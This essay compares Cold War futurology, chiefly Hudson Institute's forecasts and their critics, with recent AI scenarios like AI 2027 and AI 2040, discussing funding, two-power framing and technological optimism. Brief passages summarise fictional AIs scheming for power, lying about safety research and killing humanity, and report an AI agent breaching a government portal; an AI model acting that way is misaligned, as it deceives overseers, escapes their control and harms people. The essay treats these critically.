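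*Mankind 2000* (Jungk and Galtung, 1969) made the objection in its most political form. The book contains the proceedings of a conference that the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung organised in Oslo in 1967. In a postscript that Andersson quotes at length, Jungk and Galtung wrote that government departments, military establishments or large corporations had ordered and financed at least four fifths of the work in the field. They added that most developing nations seemed to accept that their future lay in catching up with the developed nations' present. This meant that only rich nations were seen as having a future of their own, so only they could define the future and spread their images of it. Jungk and Galtung wrote that "the future belongs to all of us, not to small oligarchic groups or interests," and wanted futures research to become international and democratic as soon as possible.

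Andersson gives no count to support the four-fifths figure, so it is probably best read as an informed guess. The military did fund some unlikely work, however. The Office of Naval Research sponsored *Futurism* (Oxenfeldt, 1973), which was about the movement itself and was written for a research bureau at Columbia University.

According to Ideas Bank's *60 Key Works*, Galtung's own contribution to the volume objected to a division of labour in which ideologists establish values, scientists establish trends and politicians adjust means to ends. Under that arrangement, a scientist who only extends trends leaves the choice of values to whoever commissioned the study, so the source of the money would matter even if every forecaster were honest.

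### From the funder's question to the public's future

Together, these criticisms form a three-step argument. Those who pay for forecasts choose the questions. The answers shape what officials and the public think is possible. People then act on those beliefs, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. The argument needs all three steps, but some have stronger evidence than others.

Andersson found an example in the Ford Foundation's archive of a funder trying to choose the questions. A programme officer at the foundation suggested a future-oriented think tank for France, and in 1962 the political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel applied for a grant to study the future of democratic institutions. The foundation wanted a liberal alternative to the Marxist-influenced planning of the Third World, and it promptly sent him to Poona, India, to open a second office. But de Jouvenel soon dropped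 his plan for a detailed study of African and Asian countries and wrote a philosophical book about what people can know about the future. The foundation's staff complained that he had strayed from the purpose, and they did not renew the grant when it ran out in 1967.

Another possible reason for this, according to Andersson, is that American interest in France waned after de Gaulle's break with NATO in 1966. The foundation could end the project, but it could not make de Jouvenel write what it wanted. He spent several years of American money on work that his patrons had not asked for, and Andersson says his book became something like the bible of futures research, including for critics of American forecasting.

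Forecasters can also narrow what seems possible without meaning to. In RAND's Delphi study of 1964, experts estimated whether and when developments would happen. They then saw the majority view and could revise their answers. Gordon and Helmer, who ran the study, took agreement as a sign of accuracy. A quarter of the experts described nuclear war as highly probable. Critics objected that the method had experts estimate the probability of such a war without considering whether anyone should want one.

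The complaint in *Mankind 2000* about poor countries applies more directly to Hudson. Kahn and Wiener's scale runs from preindustrial to postindustrial, so progress for India meant moving towards a position that the United States already held or would reach first. The scale has no category for a country that wants to become a different kind of society.

Kahn's advice that President Johnson should not promise to narrow the gap between rich and poor shows how a forecast can rule out a political aim. If Kahn was right, his advice was useful because it saved Johnson from making an empty promise. The critics' objection holds only if the forecast was wrong, or if the gap kept growing partly because politicians believed they could do nothing about it.

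An example with invented numbers shows how forecasters could produce the conflict they predict. Two rival governments each choose between restraint and an arms race. Restraint is worth 4 to a government if its rival also holds back, and 0 if the rival races. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival will race, restraint is worth 4(1 − p) and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p. Restraint is therefore better only while p is below one third. A forecast that raises both governments' estimate of p from 25 to 40 per cent leads both to race, although both would be better off if neither did.

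The result depends on the payoffs. If racing against a rival that holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the forecast doesn't change the decision. Jungk's fear is therefore most plausible when governments are undecided and would prefer mutual restraint. Forecasters who encourage governments that already have strong reasons to race may deserve blame, but they don't cause the race.

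### Critics of planning in Washington and Moscow

Marcus Raskin, who co-founded the left-wing Institute for Policy Studies, thought that self-fulfilling forecasts were often deliberate. In a 1977 essay for Partisan Review, he argued that futurologists who attach themselves to business, government or the military intend their predictions to have practical consequences, and that those institutions then arrange society to make the predictions come true. He wrote that these futurologists treat other people as interchangeable units in an organisation and reserve the difficult choices for elites.

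Raskin accused Bell and his colleagues on the Commission on the Year 2000 of assuming that a "mandarin technocratic class" would share power with capitalists and the military. He wrote that they also hoped to spread upper-class comforts to everyone through "technological magic", without class struggle or redistribution. This is partly fair, since Bell did expect existing goods and privileges to spread. But Bell was too sceptical about new technology for the charge of magic to fit him. It fits *AI 2040* better, since that scenario describes very rapid growth and a dividend for every citizen.

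Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, a historian and sociologist who ran a section on social prediction in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, criticised Western futurology. His essay on "bourgeois futurology" appeared in the Toffler anthology that reprinted Kahn and Wiener's defence of scenarios. The Soviet position was that Eastern forecasting was scientific because it rested on dialectical Marxism, and Western forecasting was bourgeois.

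Bestuzhev-Lada could not speak freely. According to Andersson, the idea of an open future was dangerous in the Soviet Union, and Bestuzhev-Lada used Marxist jargon to disguise the Western futures studies he introduced there. The authorities apparently threatened him with prison when he returned from an international conference in Bucharest in 1972. At the same conference, a Communist Party representative objected to the "s" in "futures" because the plural contradicted party doctrine. Two later presidents of the World Futures Studies Federation, which grew out of the conference, told Andersson about the dispute.

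These pressures are a good reason to discount Bestuzhev-Lada's praise of Soviet forecasting, but they do not make his criticism of the West wrong. They also count against the idea that private money was the problem. The Soviet state fully controlled its forecasters, and Bestuzhev-Lada described the task as getting people to act decisively to create the future they desired. Andersson remarks that Helmer could have written the same phrase at RAND.

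### AI stories and the sense of a settled path

Recent critics make a similar argument about AI, focusing on how stories limit what seems possible. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen urges faster technological growth and treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to serve marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps present the path of AI as predetermined, and that this narrows the policies people consider. MIRI's camp pushes for central control, Andreessen's rejects regulation, and some scholars in DAIR's think reform is futile.

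Oldenburg and Papyshev's readings of the manifestos don't fully support this conclusion. MIRI calls for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, which would make no sense if the path were fixed. DAIR, as they describe it, thinks people can reshape AI or refuse it altogether. Oldenburg and Papyshev also read only one text from each camp, which can show only how the camp writes, and they don't trace any government decision to a text.

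Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach that is closer to actual decisions because it covers policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments describe AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. This is evidence that governments use the language of inevitability, though it does not show where they got it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that critical scholarship helped inform the European Union's AI Act. If so, writers hostile to much of the industry have influenced a major law, which is hard to explain if the best-funded view always prevails.

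Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues on conceptual grounds that common stories about AI set the terms on which a society negotiates over the technology. When people say that an AI system acts or decides, for example, they lose sight of the company or authority that built or deployed it for its own purposes. This warning is useful even to someone who rejects his view that current systems have no meaningful agency.

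The objection applies only in part to *AI 2027*. The AIs in the scenario do plot, but the ending depends on a choice by OpenBrain's leaders and a few officials. Only they can change the outcome at that point, and the scenario treats most earlier events as fixed, including the lack of meaningful regulation.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* fits the criticism much better. Officials who accept both his trend lines and his claim that the "free world" has to win the race have little left to decide except how quickly to build and how to keep the work secret.

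In terms of the arms-race example, Aschenbrenner raises the reader's estimate that China will race and makes racing look like the sensible response. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, also raises that estimate, because China stays close behind in the scenario, but it makes racing look far less attractive, since everybody dies in the race ending. The plot also shows the danger of race rhetoric, because the misaligned AIs cite the rivalry with China to argue for being given more power. Still, a reader who believes in the Chinese threat but doubts that the AIs would turn on their makers could finish *AI 2027* more willing to race than before.

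### Hudson's clients and the AI Futures Project's donors

Hudson sold studies to clients such as the Department of Defense, and its long-range work supported that business even when no client had ordered it. But *The Year 2000* began as a paper for Bell's Carnegie-funded Commission, so it is not a clear case of the military buying a forecast.

The AI Futures Project differs from Hudson in an important way: it is a nonprofit funded by donations and grants, so it does not write its scenarios to a client's order. But the Ford Foundation's dealings with de Jouvenel suggest that charitable money should not be treated as neutral. Donors can influence conclusions by choosing whom to support. If the project's donors already fear an AI catastrophe, it would probably be harder to raise money for a scenario in which AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This influence would be weaker than that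 of a contract, and it would push the project towards alarm about AI instead of confidence in it.

Aschenbrenner's case is closer to what Jungk had in mind. Investors who believe his essay have a reason to put money into the AGI fund he launched alongside it, though that doesn't make his forecast wrong.

### Whether a scenario has changed a decision

One well-known story about a forecast changing policy came from Jungk himself, who wrote in his 1952 book that a computer-generated recommendation had led to General MacArthur's recall from command of the American troops in Korea. Der Spiegel repeated the story in 1956, and Eberspächer says it served for years as an example of how computer forecasts influenced politics. Among Jungk's papers, Eberspächer found a 1971 letter from a student who had read the story in an essay by the sociologist Helmut Klages. Klages had told the student that he had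 taken it from Jungk's book and knew nothing more.

West Germany provides a more solid test, and it counts against the view that governments obey the forecasts they buy. The Centre Berlin for Futures Research promised its customers more control over the future, and around 1970 the federal government gave it two million marks for a project to improve planning in the ministries. Civil servants complained that the researchers had no experience of administration, and even an official who had first welcomed them later found their texts unintelligible. The government dropped the project because it did not find it useful, and its reform group turned to the consultants McKinsey instead.

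Another West German project used similar methods to challenge military orthodoxy. A group under the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker simulated the effects of a nuclear war on the country's territory and found no scenario in which West Germany could defend itself. The result supported Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of détente with the East. Brandt already favoured that policy, so the result may only have given him another argument for it, but the project shows that scenario methods did not have to serve the arms race.

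Andersson describes a similar effect on a larger scale. By the late 1960s, forecasters' computer simulations had encouraged people to see the world as a single, fragile system. The peace and environmental movements acted on that picture, and they were among the strongest critics of the institutions that had paid for the early forecasting methods. So the critics were right that forecasts can change how people act, but the funders could not control who used them or for what.

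There is less evidence about *AI 2027*. Vice President Vance has read it, but that doesn't show whether it changed any of his decisions, or whether it made him more worried about AI or about China. The clearest effect the AI Futures Project has described is on its own policy priorities, which changed while its staff were drafting the next scenario.

A warning is also harder to test than an ordinary forecast. Raskin complained that futurologists had kept prophecy's fortune-telling and dropped its older form, in which a prophet tells people to reform or face punishment. *AI 2027* partly returns to that older form, since Kokotajlo and colleagues hope their story will not come true. If governments slowed AI development because of it and no catastrophe followed, sceptics could say there had never been any danger.

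*AI 2040* recommends slowing down, which is the opposite of what Jungk feared from forecasters who worked for the military. But he and Galtung also cared about who would make the decisions. Even if Plan A's joint controls on chips and AI capability prevented cheating, they would give the American and Chinese governments great power over a technology everyone else would depend on. A later government could keep those controls but abandon the mutual audits or the citizens' dividend. A plan meant to prevent a catastrophe would then have strengthened a small group at everyone else's expense.

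## Whether a world of two rival powers is too narrow a frame

Plan A would leave two governments in charge of a technology that every other country depends on. Hudson's critics found a similar focus on two powers in its work. They said that Kahn and his staff viewed the world from the United States, as a contest with the Soviet Union, and treated every other country as secondary. The complaint covers two faults that can occur separately. A scenario may give too few countries the power to change the outcome, or it may include many countries but measure them all by how closely they resemble the United States. European critics such as Jungk and Galtung mostly made the complaint about futurology in general, while Brazilians made it about Hudson itself because Hudson had drawn up a plan for their country.

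### Poor countries, the Soviet Union and Japan

Kahn and Wiener sorted every country into five classes by income per head. Poor countries could move up quickly or slowly, but they could do little else in the eight variations on the Standard World. Those variations depend on cooperation among the powers, the fortunes of Communism, or a surge by Europe or Japan. China figures in them as a Communist power, but none begins with a decision by India, Brazil or a group of raw-material exporters, such as the one behind the oil embargo of 1973.

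Communism could weaken or gain strength in the variations, but the Soviet Union survived in all of them. It broke up in 1991, after the Polish trade union Solidarity had challenged Communist rule and Hungary had opened its border with Austria. The two-power frame therefore left out the collapse of one of those powers, which smaller countries helped bring about. Very few people in 1967 expected the collapse, so it is weak evidence of any special fault at Hudson. It is stronger evidence of a limit in the method, because variations that all keep the same major powers can't show what happens if one of them disappears.

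Kahn's *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970) is the best evidence that he saw more than two powers. Japan's income per head was then well under half of America's. Kahn expected it to catch up by about the end of the century, and thought that such a rich country would come to want political and probably military power to match, perhaps including nuclear weapons. He was right about much of this. At market exchange rates, Japanese income per head passed the American level in the late 1980s, though growth stalled in the 1990s and Japan has not built nuclear weapons. The book added a third power, but one that rose by the same means as the first two, and Kahn expected it to behave much as the Americans and Soviets had.

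### The lakes that Hudson planned for the Amazon

Hudson's plan for South America shows what this ranking of places could mean for a region near the bottom. Lovejoy and Queiroz (2018), in *The Amazon as a Low-Cost Arena in the Cold War's Game*, trace the plan to a Latin American development conference in October 1964. Kahn and Robert Panero, who handled Colombia and Brazil for the institute, wanted to dam rivers and create a series of artificial lakes, so that ships could sail between the Amazon and Buenos Aires.

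Panero and Kahn sorted South America into three categories. Category A contained industrial cities such as São Paulo and Buenos Aires, and Category B contained farming regions whose people were moving to those cities. Category C, almost four fifths of the continent, had few people and little investment. It included most of the Amazon basin, which they called "unexplored, economically uninhabited, unused and actually ignored".

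The largest lake would have required a dam near Monte Alegre, in the Brazilian state of Pará, to raise the Amazon by an average of thirty metres. Hudson expected the lake to flood about 400,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Germany, and to make possible 100,000 megawatts of hydroelectric power, a quarter of what the United States then had installed. Panero put the benefits at twenty times the costs, which he first estimated at $50 million to $200 million and then at $1.5 billion. If he based the ratio on the first estimate, the benefits were worth $1 billion to $4 billion. That is between 0.7 and 2.7 times the second estimate, so the lake could have lost money.

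The geography was also weak. Hudson's plans left out waterfalls on the Negro and Madeira-Mamoré rivers that would have blocked ships, and they offered Bolivia a route to the Pacific without explaining how to get past the Andes. Panero himself admitted that the forest might hide changes in elevation. When the Brazilian oil company Petrobras studied the terrain, its most pessimistic result was that about 40 per cent of the city of Manaus and all of the city of Itacoatiara would be under water.

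Arthur Cezar Ferreira Reis, the governor of Amazonas, called Hudson's interest in the basin a threat and urged Brazil to integrate the region quickly. *Flying Thinktank Over the Amazon* (1967), an article from the North American Congress on Latin America, reports that he walked out of one meeting in disgust. It also quotes Wiener, Kahn's co-author, as denying that Hudson staff had done studies in the Brazilian Amazon or even visited it. This may have been literally true when he said it, since Hudson did not show Brazil's planning minister the plan for the great Amazon lake until February 1967. But Hudson had been promoting lakes for the continent since 1964.

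Members of the opposition party also objected, and some Brazilians feared that an international body with American members would end up managing the basin. The interior minister, General Albuquerque Lima, wanted Brazil to occupy the region with the support of its own armed forces. The project also had Brazilian supporters. The agronomist Felisberto Camargo called the general's idea stupid and put his hopes in the navy, and a congressman from Acre, Nosser Almeida, asked for a calm examination of whether the lake might help unify the country. Panero flew to Brazil to save the plan, but the lake was never built.

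Lovejoy and Queiroz looked for a link to the Cold War but found no clear one. They did find signs that Hudson was close to Washington. The US government gave Hudson an inventory of likely mineral deposits from a military mapping agreement with Brazil that forbade sharing such material. This supports the charge that Hudson saw the Amazon from a US point of view, but offers little evidence that it saw the region in terms of the rivalry with Moscow.

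The Brazilian government moved away from the East-West frame under President Costa e Silva, who took office in 1967. He dropped his predecessor's automatic alignment with the United States and began to think in terms of North and South instead. The change did not make his government more attentive to the people of the Amazon. Albuquerque Lima spoke of the region's "empty spaces", much as Panero and Kahn had, so Brazilians could overlook the inhabitants as easily as foreigners could. Monteiro da Costa (2025), in *Amazônia, território e soberania nacional*, still counts the lakes among the historical disputes over who controls the region.

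### A world model from Bariloche

Latin American researchers answered a different set of Northern forecasters with a forecast of their own. In 1970, a meeting in Rio de Janeiro discussed the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that growth in population and industry would run into physical limits. The Latin Americans present disliked the model's assumptions and asked the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina to build another. Helio Jaguaribe, a Brazilian political scientist on the committee behind the new model, summed up the objection in *El estudio del futuro y de la supervivencia del hombre*, writing that the old model predicted only demographic or physical catastrophes and made no allowance for how societies would react.

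*Catastrophe or new society?* (Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues, 1976) ran its projections to 2060. Kahn and Wiener had asked where present trends would lead, whereas Herrera and colleagues started from a goal, a world in which everybody has enough food, housing and education, and calculated how much growth and how large a transfer of resources it would take to get there.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a region produces half of what its people need, and that its population grows by 2 per cent a year and its output by 4 per cent. If these trends continue, output per head doubles in about 36 years. A planner who insists on meeting everyone's needs in 20 years works backwards from that goal and finds that output per head must grow by about 3.5 per cent a year, so total output must grow by about 5.6 per cent. Unlike someone who only extends the trend, the planner then has a reason to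 look for the missing 1.6 points in investment at home, a different distribution of what the region already produces, or help from abroad.

The Bariloche model also groups the developed countries of East and West into a single region, separate from Latin America, Africa and Asia, which makes the Cold War a conflict within the rich part of the world.

The book answers Hudson only indirectly, because Kahn also disliked *The Limits to Growth*. *The Next 200 Years*, published the same year, also denied that physical limits would stop growth. Kahn expected wealth to reach the poor countries as growth continued, while Herrera and colleagues made redistribution a condition of success. Their argument is weakest on politics, because even if a transfer would be enough, rich countries might not agree to it. According to *Resignifying “the old” and reconfiguring “the new”*, a later Argentine reassessment,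 the book won recognition only as the ideological counterpart of *The Limits to Growth*.

### Who acts in *AI 2027*

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the plot as an arms race in which the US and China both cut corners on safety and automate their economies over public objections. The two countries are not equals in the scenario, however, and it portrays China more sympathetically than race rhetoric would suggest.

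In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China's goal at first differs from America's. Its General Secretary has long dreamed of building up physical manufacturing and avoiding what he sees as American decadence, and he is suspicious of software companies. In mid-2026 the hawks in his party persuade him that he can't ignore the race, and he nationalises AI research. From then on China abandons this alternative path and pursues the same goal as America with fewer chips. By August 2027 even the doves in Beijing propose stealing another model, perhaps by breaking into a data centre, while the hawks want to move against Taiwan.

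China also keeps asking for a deal. Its diplomats propose arms control that August, without success. In the race ending, the General Secretary offers large concessions in return for a pause, because he fears that American AI could bring down his government and because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president why he would stop while winning, and the president continues. In the slowdown ending, China still wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. The talks fail because neither government wants to look weak or trusts the available checks.

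China therefore reacts for most of the story, and Americans make the decisive choice in a six-to-four vote of OpenBrain's oversight committee. DeepCent matters mainly because it is two months behind, which makes a pause look dangerous. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which covers mainly the first few days after publication, found that many reports left out China, DeepCent and the race, so many early readers in China may not have known that their country was in the story.

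Other governments have smaller roles. Britain had an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public releases as deployment, so Britain knows nothing about the systems in use inside the company. The EU is equally uninformed. In August 2027 the United States gives its closest intelligence allies some information and limited access to Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. When the truth leaks in October, European leaders hold summits and demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. This has no apparent effect on the American committee's vote.

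What these countries receive depends on the ending. In the race ending, the rival AIs propose a joint successor that will supposedly want America and China to flourish, with the rest of humanity added in parentheses. Robot factories spread around the world in late 2029, and a few months later the AI kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, Russia hints at countermeasures in February 2028, Europeans call for their own AI effort, and the Middle East, Africa and South America recognise their "growing irrelevance". Countries later join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. Kokotajlo and colleagues did notice the question this raises. In March 2028 they have the committee ask whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, and the committee mostly avoids answering.

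The scenario's figures for computing power make its focus on two powers harder to justify. In August 2027, American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China holds 10. The other 20 per cent, twice China's share, is spread across many countries and companies that barely appear in the scenario. Chips scattered this way are much less useful than China's concentrated 10 per cent. But China's chips were scattered too until the state pooled them, and in the slowdown ending the American president pools the chips of five rival companies. If half of the remaining 20 per cent had gone into one project in 2026, that project would have matched DeepCent in chips.

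Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a European effort fails in 2028 because European AI is not good enough by then. That is a reasonable explanation for 2028, but it doesn't explain why no third country tries in 2026, when the General Secretary does. The scenario therefore holds the role of third countries fixed for most of its length.

### What *AI 2040* offers everyone else

*AI 2040* turns the two-power frame into a policy. *Executive summary*, a reader's summary by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes the United States and China "and by extension the rest of the world" agreeing to pause. Bringing in the rest of the world would take a lot of diplomacy. As Astral Codex Ten explains, auditors in the chip factories would have to check that every new chip goes to a monitored data centre. Some of the most important factories are in Taiwan, so the plan needs other governments to let the auditors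 in.

The plan shares money much more freely than influence. According to the investor site Webull, the US government would collect fees for computing power and robots and pay most of the proceeds to American adults. The dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. About four billion adults elsewhere would get an average of $1,200 a year from the US government. China is not among the recipients because it has a similar boom of its own.

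An American would get 37.5 times as much as a recipient abroad if the $1,200 figure is for 2032, and more than 800 times as much if it is for 2035. Four billion payments of $1,200 would still total $4.8 trillion a year, more than twenty times what rich countries now give in official aid. Each payment works out at about $3.29 a day, slightly above the World Bank's current line for extreme poverty, so it could roughly double the income of the world's poorest people.

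Someone who judges the plan in *AI 2040* by whether it ends extreme poverty may well approve of it, but someone who cares about equal standing will notice that an American adult receives a dividend while a Nigerian adult receives a grant from a foreign government, whose voters can cancel it. In a forecast, this would be a plausible guess about American generosity, but *AI 2040* is a recommendation. It could have given other countries a claim on the fees or a vote on the ceiling for AI capability, and it is fair to ask why it did not.

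Averages can conceal the gap. A reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues quoted a footnote from *AI 2040* in which the real wealth of the average human rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. (He was pointing out that the footnote mistakenly read "200x orders of magnitude".) A mean can rise 200-fold even if most people see only a small part of the gain.

Another reader, Tóth Csaba, questioned whether American politicians would see the world this way. The plan assumes that by 2028 they will treat AI as inseparable from the competition with China. Tóth thought that most of them regard the two as unrelated, and that even China, clearly the largest foreign-policy problem, does not reliably shape what Washington does. He cited Iran, Venezuela and Greenland as examples. If he is right, a two-power frame may be too simple even to describe how one of those powers behaves.

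### Europe's part in European scenarios

Scenarios written in Europe offer a partial check on the two-power frame, because their authors had an obvious reason to give Europe a role. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. The number of important actors varies between the scenarios, whereas it is fixed in *AI 2027*.

In "Plateau", slower progress gives Europe a chance to catch up. Several countries announce projects worth billions of euros, often with private money from the Middle East, and before the end of 2025 the leading company in one member state almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. In reality, no European company came that close. By early 2027, talk of an arms race has largely faded because officials no longer expect AI to give anyone a decisive military advantage. Smaller models that run on phones and laptops spread,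 and communities adapt them to their own languages.

One of its endings goes badly when a research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful open model and hackers use the versions that spread online. The EU then turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing the largest models. Europe is one of three powers making laws in this ending, whereas in *AI 2027* it can only hold summits.

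In "Big AI", by contrast, AI systems become much more capable, access to computing power decides who leads, and a few dominant companies take control. China falls behind because it lacks hardware, and Europe stalls because its members disagree. So even writers with good reason to include Europe give it a large role only when AI progress is slow and cheap models are good enough. This suggests that *AI 2027* focuses on so few actors less because of an American habit of mind than because it assumes AI will progress quickly. The Centre's viewpoint is also limited. "Plateau" includes investors from the Middle East but no specific actors from Africa or Latin America.

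### What a third country could change

The best defence of the two-power frame is that it matches where the chips and the leading laboratories are. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most capable models, so a scenario in which Brazil or Kenya determined the fate of superintelligence in 2027 would need to explain how that came about. Recent diplomacy also fits the frame. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. This is roughly the channel that *AI 2040* recommends, though a dialogue falls far short of audited data centres. The agreement is also slight evidence against *AI 2027*, in which American officials show no interest when China proposes talks.

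Owning computing power is only one way to matter, however. A country can also control something that the owners need. In *AI 2027*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips, and the world's stock of computing power doubles in about a year. Suppose Taiwan stopped shipping to American companies in October 2026. Half of their stock in October 2027 would have arrived during that year, and 80 per cent of that half would have come from Taiwan. They would therefore have about 40 per cent less computing power when the committee votes, and OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent would shrink from 2 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. If Taiwan waited until September 2027, the loss would be only about 5 per cent. (China's own supply would probably suffer too, since it includes smuggled Taiwanese chips.)

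The date of an embargo matters far more than the size of the country imposing it. An embargo a year before the vote could change the result in either direction. The Americans might accept China's offer of a treaty because they no longer expected to win, or they might refuse to pause because their lead had almost gone. The Netherlands has a similar hold over the industry through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but a Dutch embargo would take even longer to have an effect because the machines already in factories would keep working.

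Taiwan would be taking an enormous risk, because it relies on American protection and in the scenario both powers are already moving forces around the island in February 2027. But a close relationship with Washington does not guarantee obedience. Brazil's government was a dependable American ally when Hudson presented its plan for lakes in 1964, yet by late 1967 its ministers opposed the project. Brazil did, however, risk much less by turning down a dam than Taiwan would by defying the United States.

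Regulation is a less dangerous way to exert influence, and governments are already using it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, with fines if necessary. Australia opened an inquiry after an OpenAI agent breached a portal belonging to Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. In both cases governments outside the two powers are acting on their own authority, but neither case yet shows them changing what an American laboratory builds.

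*AI 2027* shows a weakness in such powers. The EU's rules apply chiefly to models that companies offer in Europe, and OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. The company can therefore obey European law fully without EU regulators knowing about its most dangerous system. Australia could investigate because the agent had reached an Australian system, but foreign investigators would have no such starting point if an AI stayed inside an American data centre.

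A third country might therefore achieve most by changing a definition. In the scenario, Britain's agreement with OpenBrain fails because it defines "deployment" as release to the public. If the term had also covered use inside the company, the British government would have learned of Agent-2 in January 2027, nine months before a leak revealed Agent-4 to the public. Britain could have secured this without any chips by negotiating a broader contract while OpenBrain still had a reason to want its goodwill. European leaders, who demand a pause in October, could then have done so in the spring, when the AIs were less capable and nobody had yet caught one lying about safety research.

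## Whether technology takes effect as fast as it is invented

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its best systems only inside the company, so AI begins to change the world before most people can use it. Hudson's critics made a broader complaint, that its authors trusted technology too much. The term "technological optimist" can describe a forecaster who expects people to invent a technology, to use it widely, or to benefit from it. A forecast can be right on one of these points and wrong on the others.

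Nuclear excavation, from Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred likely innovations, shows the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. According to Muehlhauser, the experts who later scored the list gave the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining one of the four worst ratings. The technology already existed in 1962, five years before the book came out, when the US government used it to blow a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert. The blast spread radioactive dust, and no American canal or harbour was ever built this way. Kahn and Wiener could, at least sometimes, predict the spread of a technology correctly. One of the four best-rated items was the pervasive use of computers in business, which is a forecast about use as much as invention.

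### What *The Next 200 Years* promised

Kahn wrote *The Next 200 Years* (1976) with two Hudson colleagues, the physicist William Brown and the political scientist Leon Martel, in response to *The Limits to Growth*. The public mood was against them. Potts (2018), in *Futurism, Futurology, Future Shock, Climate Change*, dates the turning point to the early 1970s, when people began to publicly challenge the idea of technological progress and to worry more about the environment.

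Kahn and his colleagues expected growth to end, but much later and at a much higher level than their opponents did. Kahn later summarised the argument in *Introduction to World Economic Development*, saying that the earth could support ten times as many people and a hundred or even two hundred times as much output. But population would probably settle at two or three times the level of the late 1970s, and output at perhaps twenty or thirty times, so average income would be roughly 7 to 15 times higher. A review in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* explains that growth would stop more because people no longer wanted it than because they had run out of anything.

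On the way there, pollution and shortages of food, energy and raw materials would be "transitory issues of a transitory era". This forecast depends partly on new inventions. Time quotes the book's promise of "virtually eternal energy sources". Kahn also expected factories to produce food by unconventional methods early in the twenty-first century.

It depends even more on poor countries using such inventions, and here the book offered mainly arithmetic. Kahn worked out what would happen if India's income per head grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or even 1 per cent, for two hundred years. Income would multiply by about 94 at the higher rate and about 7 at the lower. India becomes much richer in both cases, but the calculation assumes that its farmers, firms and governments will keep adopting better methods for two centuries.

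Kahn, Brown and Martel were more cautious about whether the effects would be good. In Goethe's play, Faust buys knowledge and power, and must then keep moving on to the next project or be damned. Some writers thought industrial civilisation had made the same bargain. In *Technology and the Faustian Bargain*, a passage that Hudson reprints, Kahn, Brown and Martel did not put it that way, but they agreed that people probably could not stop the process both voluntarily and safely. They called any concerted attempt to stop or appreciably slow progress "catastrophe-prone", because poor people wanted what rich people had and only extraordinarily repressive governments could hold them back. They would have liked to speed up some technologies while watching for dangers, and they named nuclear proliferation as an exception to their general case.

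They put the odds at "five to one or better", a probability of at least 83 per cent, that society would deal with all its serious long-term problems at a cost most people would accept. Hudson's earlier record is a reason not to rely on this number. By Muehlhauser's reading, Kahn and Wiener had given each of their hundred likely innovations a better chance than that, and fewer than half came true.

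The Faustian argument requires only that stopping be more dangerous than carrying on, not that technology be safe. It is a fair argument against zero growth for everybody. It is much weaker against restraint on a single dangerous technology, and the passage itself makes an exception for nuclear weapons. The chip controls in *AI 2040* resemble nuclear non-proliferation more than zero growth, so a reader could accept everything in the passage and still support Plan A.

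### Reviewers who faulted both camps

Lincoln Gordon, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, criticised Kahn by name within months of the book's publication. In *Limits to the Growth Debate*, Gordon (1976) complained that Kahn qualified his optimism just enough to be able to claim he had predicted whatever happened. For example, Kahn expected world population to level off at about 15 billion, but his qualifications allowed for anything between 7.5 and 30 billion. Gordon thought the difference between those two figures mattered enormously. He also could not see how Kahn could explain so well why the effects of new technologies are hard to foresee and still draw confident curves to the year 2176.

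Gordon's main objection was about the spread of wealth. Kahn thought the gap between rich and poor countries would help the poor ones grow richer. Gordon replied that this had worked best for countries only slightly behind the leaders, and that the poorest might stagnate indefinitely. World averages hid the danger, since a fourfold rise in world population would mean almost six times as many people in South Asia and almost ten times as many in Africa.

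India has done better than Gordon feared. Its income per head has grown faster than either of Kahn's rates, and its birth rate has fallen to about replacement level. Gordon's warning fits much of tropical Africa better. Kahn's confidence that modern methods would spread was therefore right for India but too general.

Gordon criticised *The Limits to Growth* at least as harshly. He wrote that it used the wrong data on resources, ignored how rising prices make people economise, overlooked technologies that already existed, and treated the world as a single unit. He agreed with Kahn that the world was not about to run out of minerals, and that rich countries could control the most harmful air and water pollution for 2 or 3 per cent of their national product. He thought the debate about limits had distracted people from the direction of growth, which would depend more on what people came to want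 than on physical constraints.

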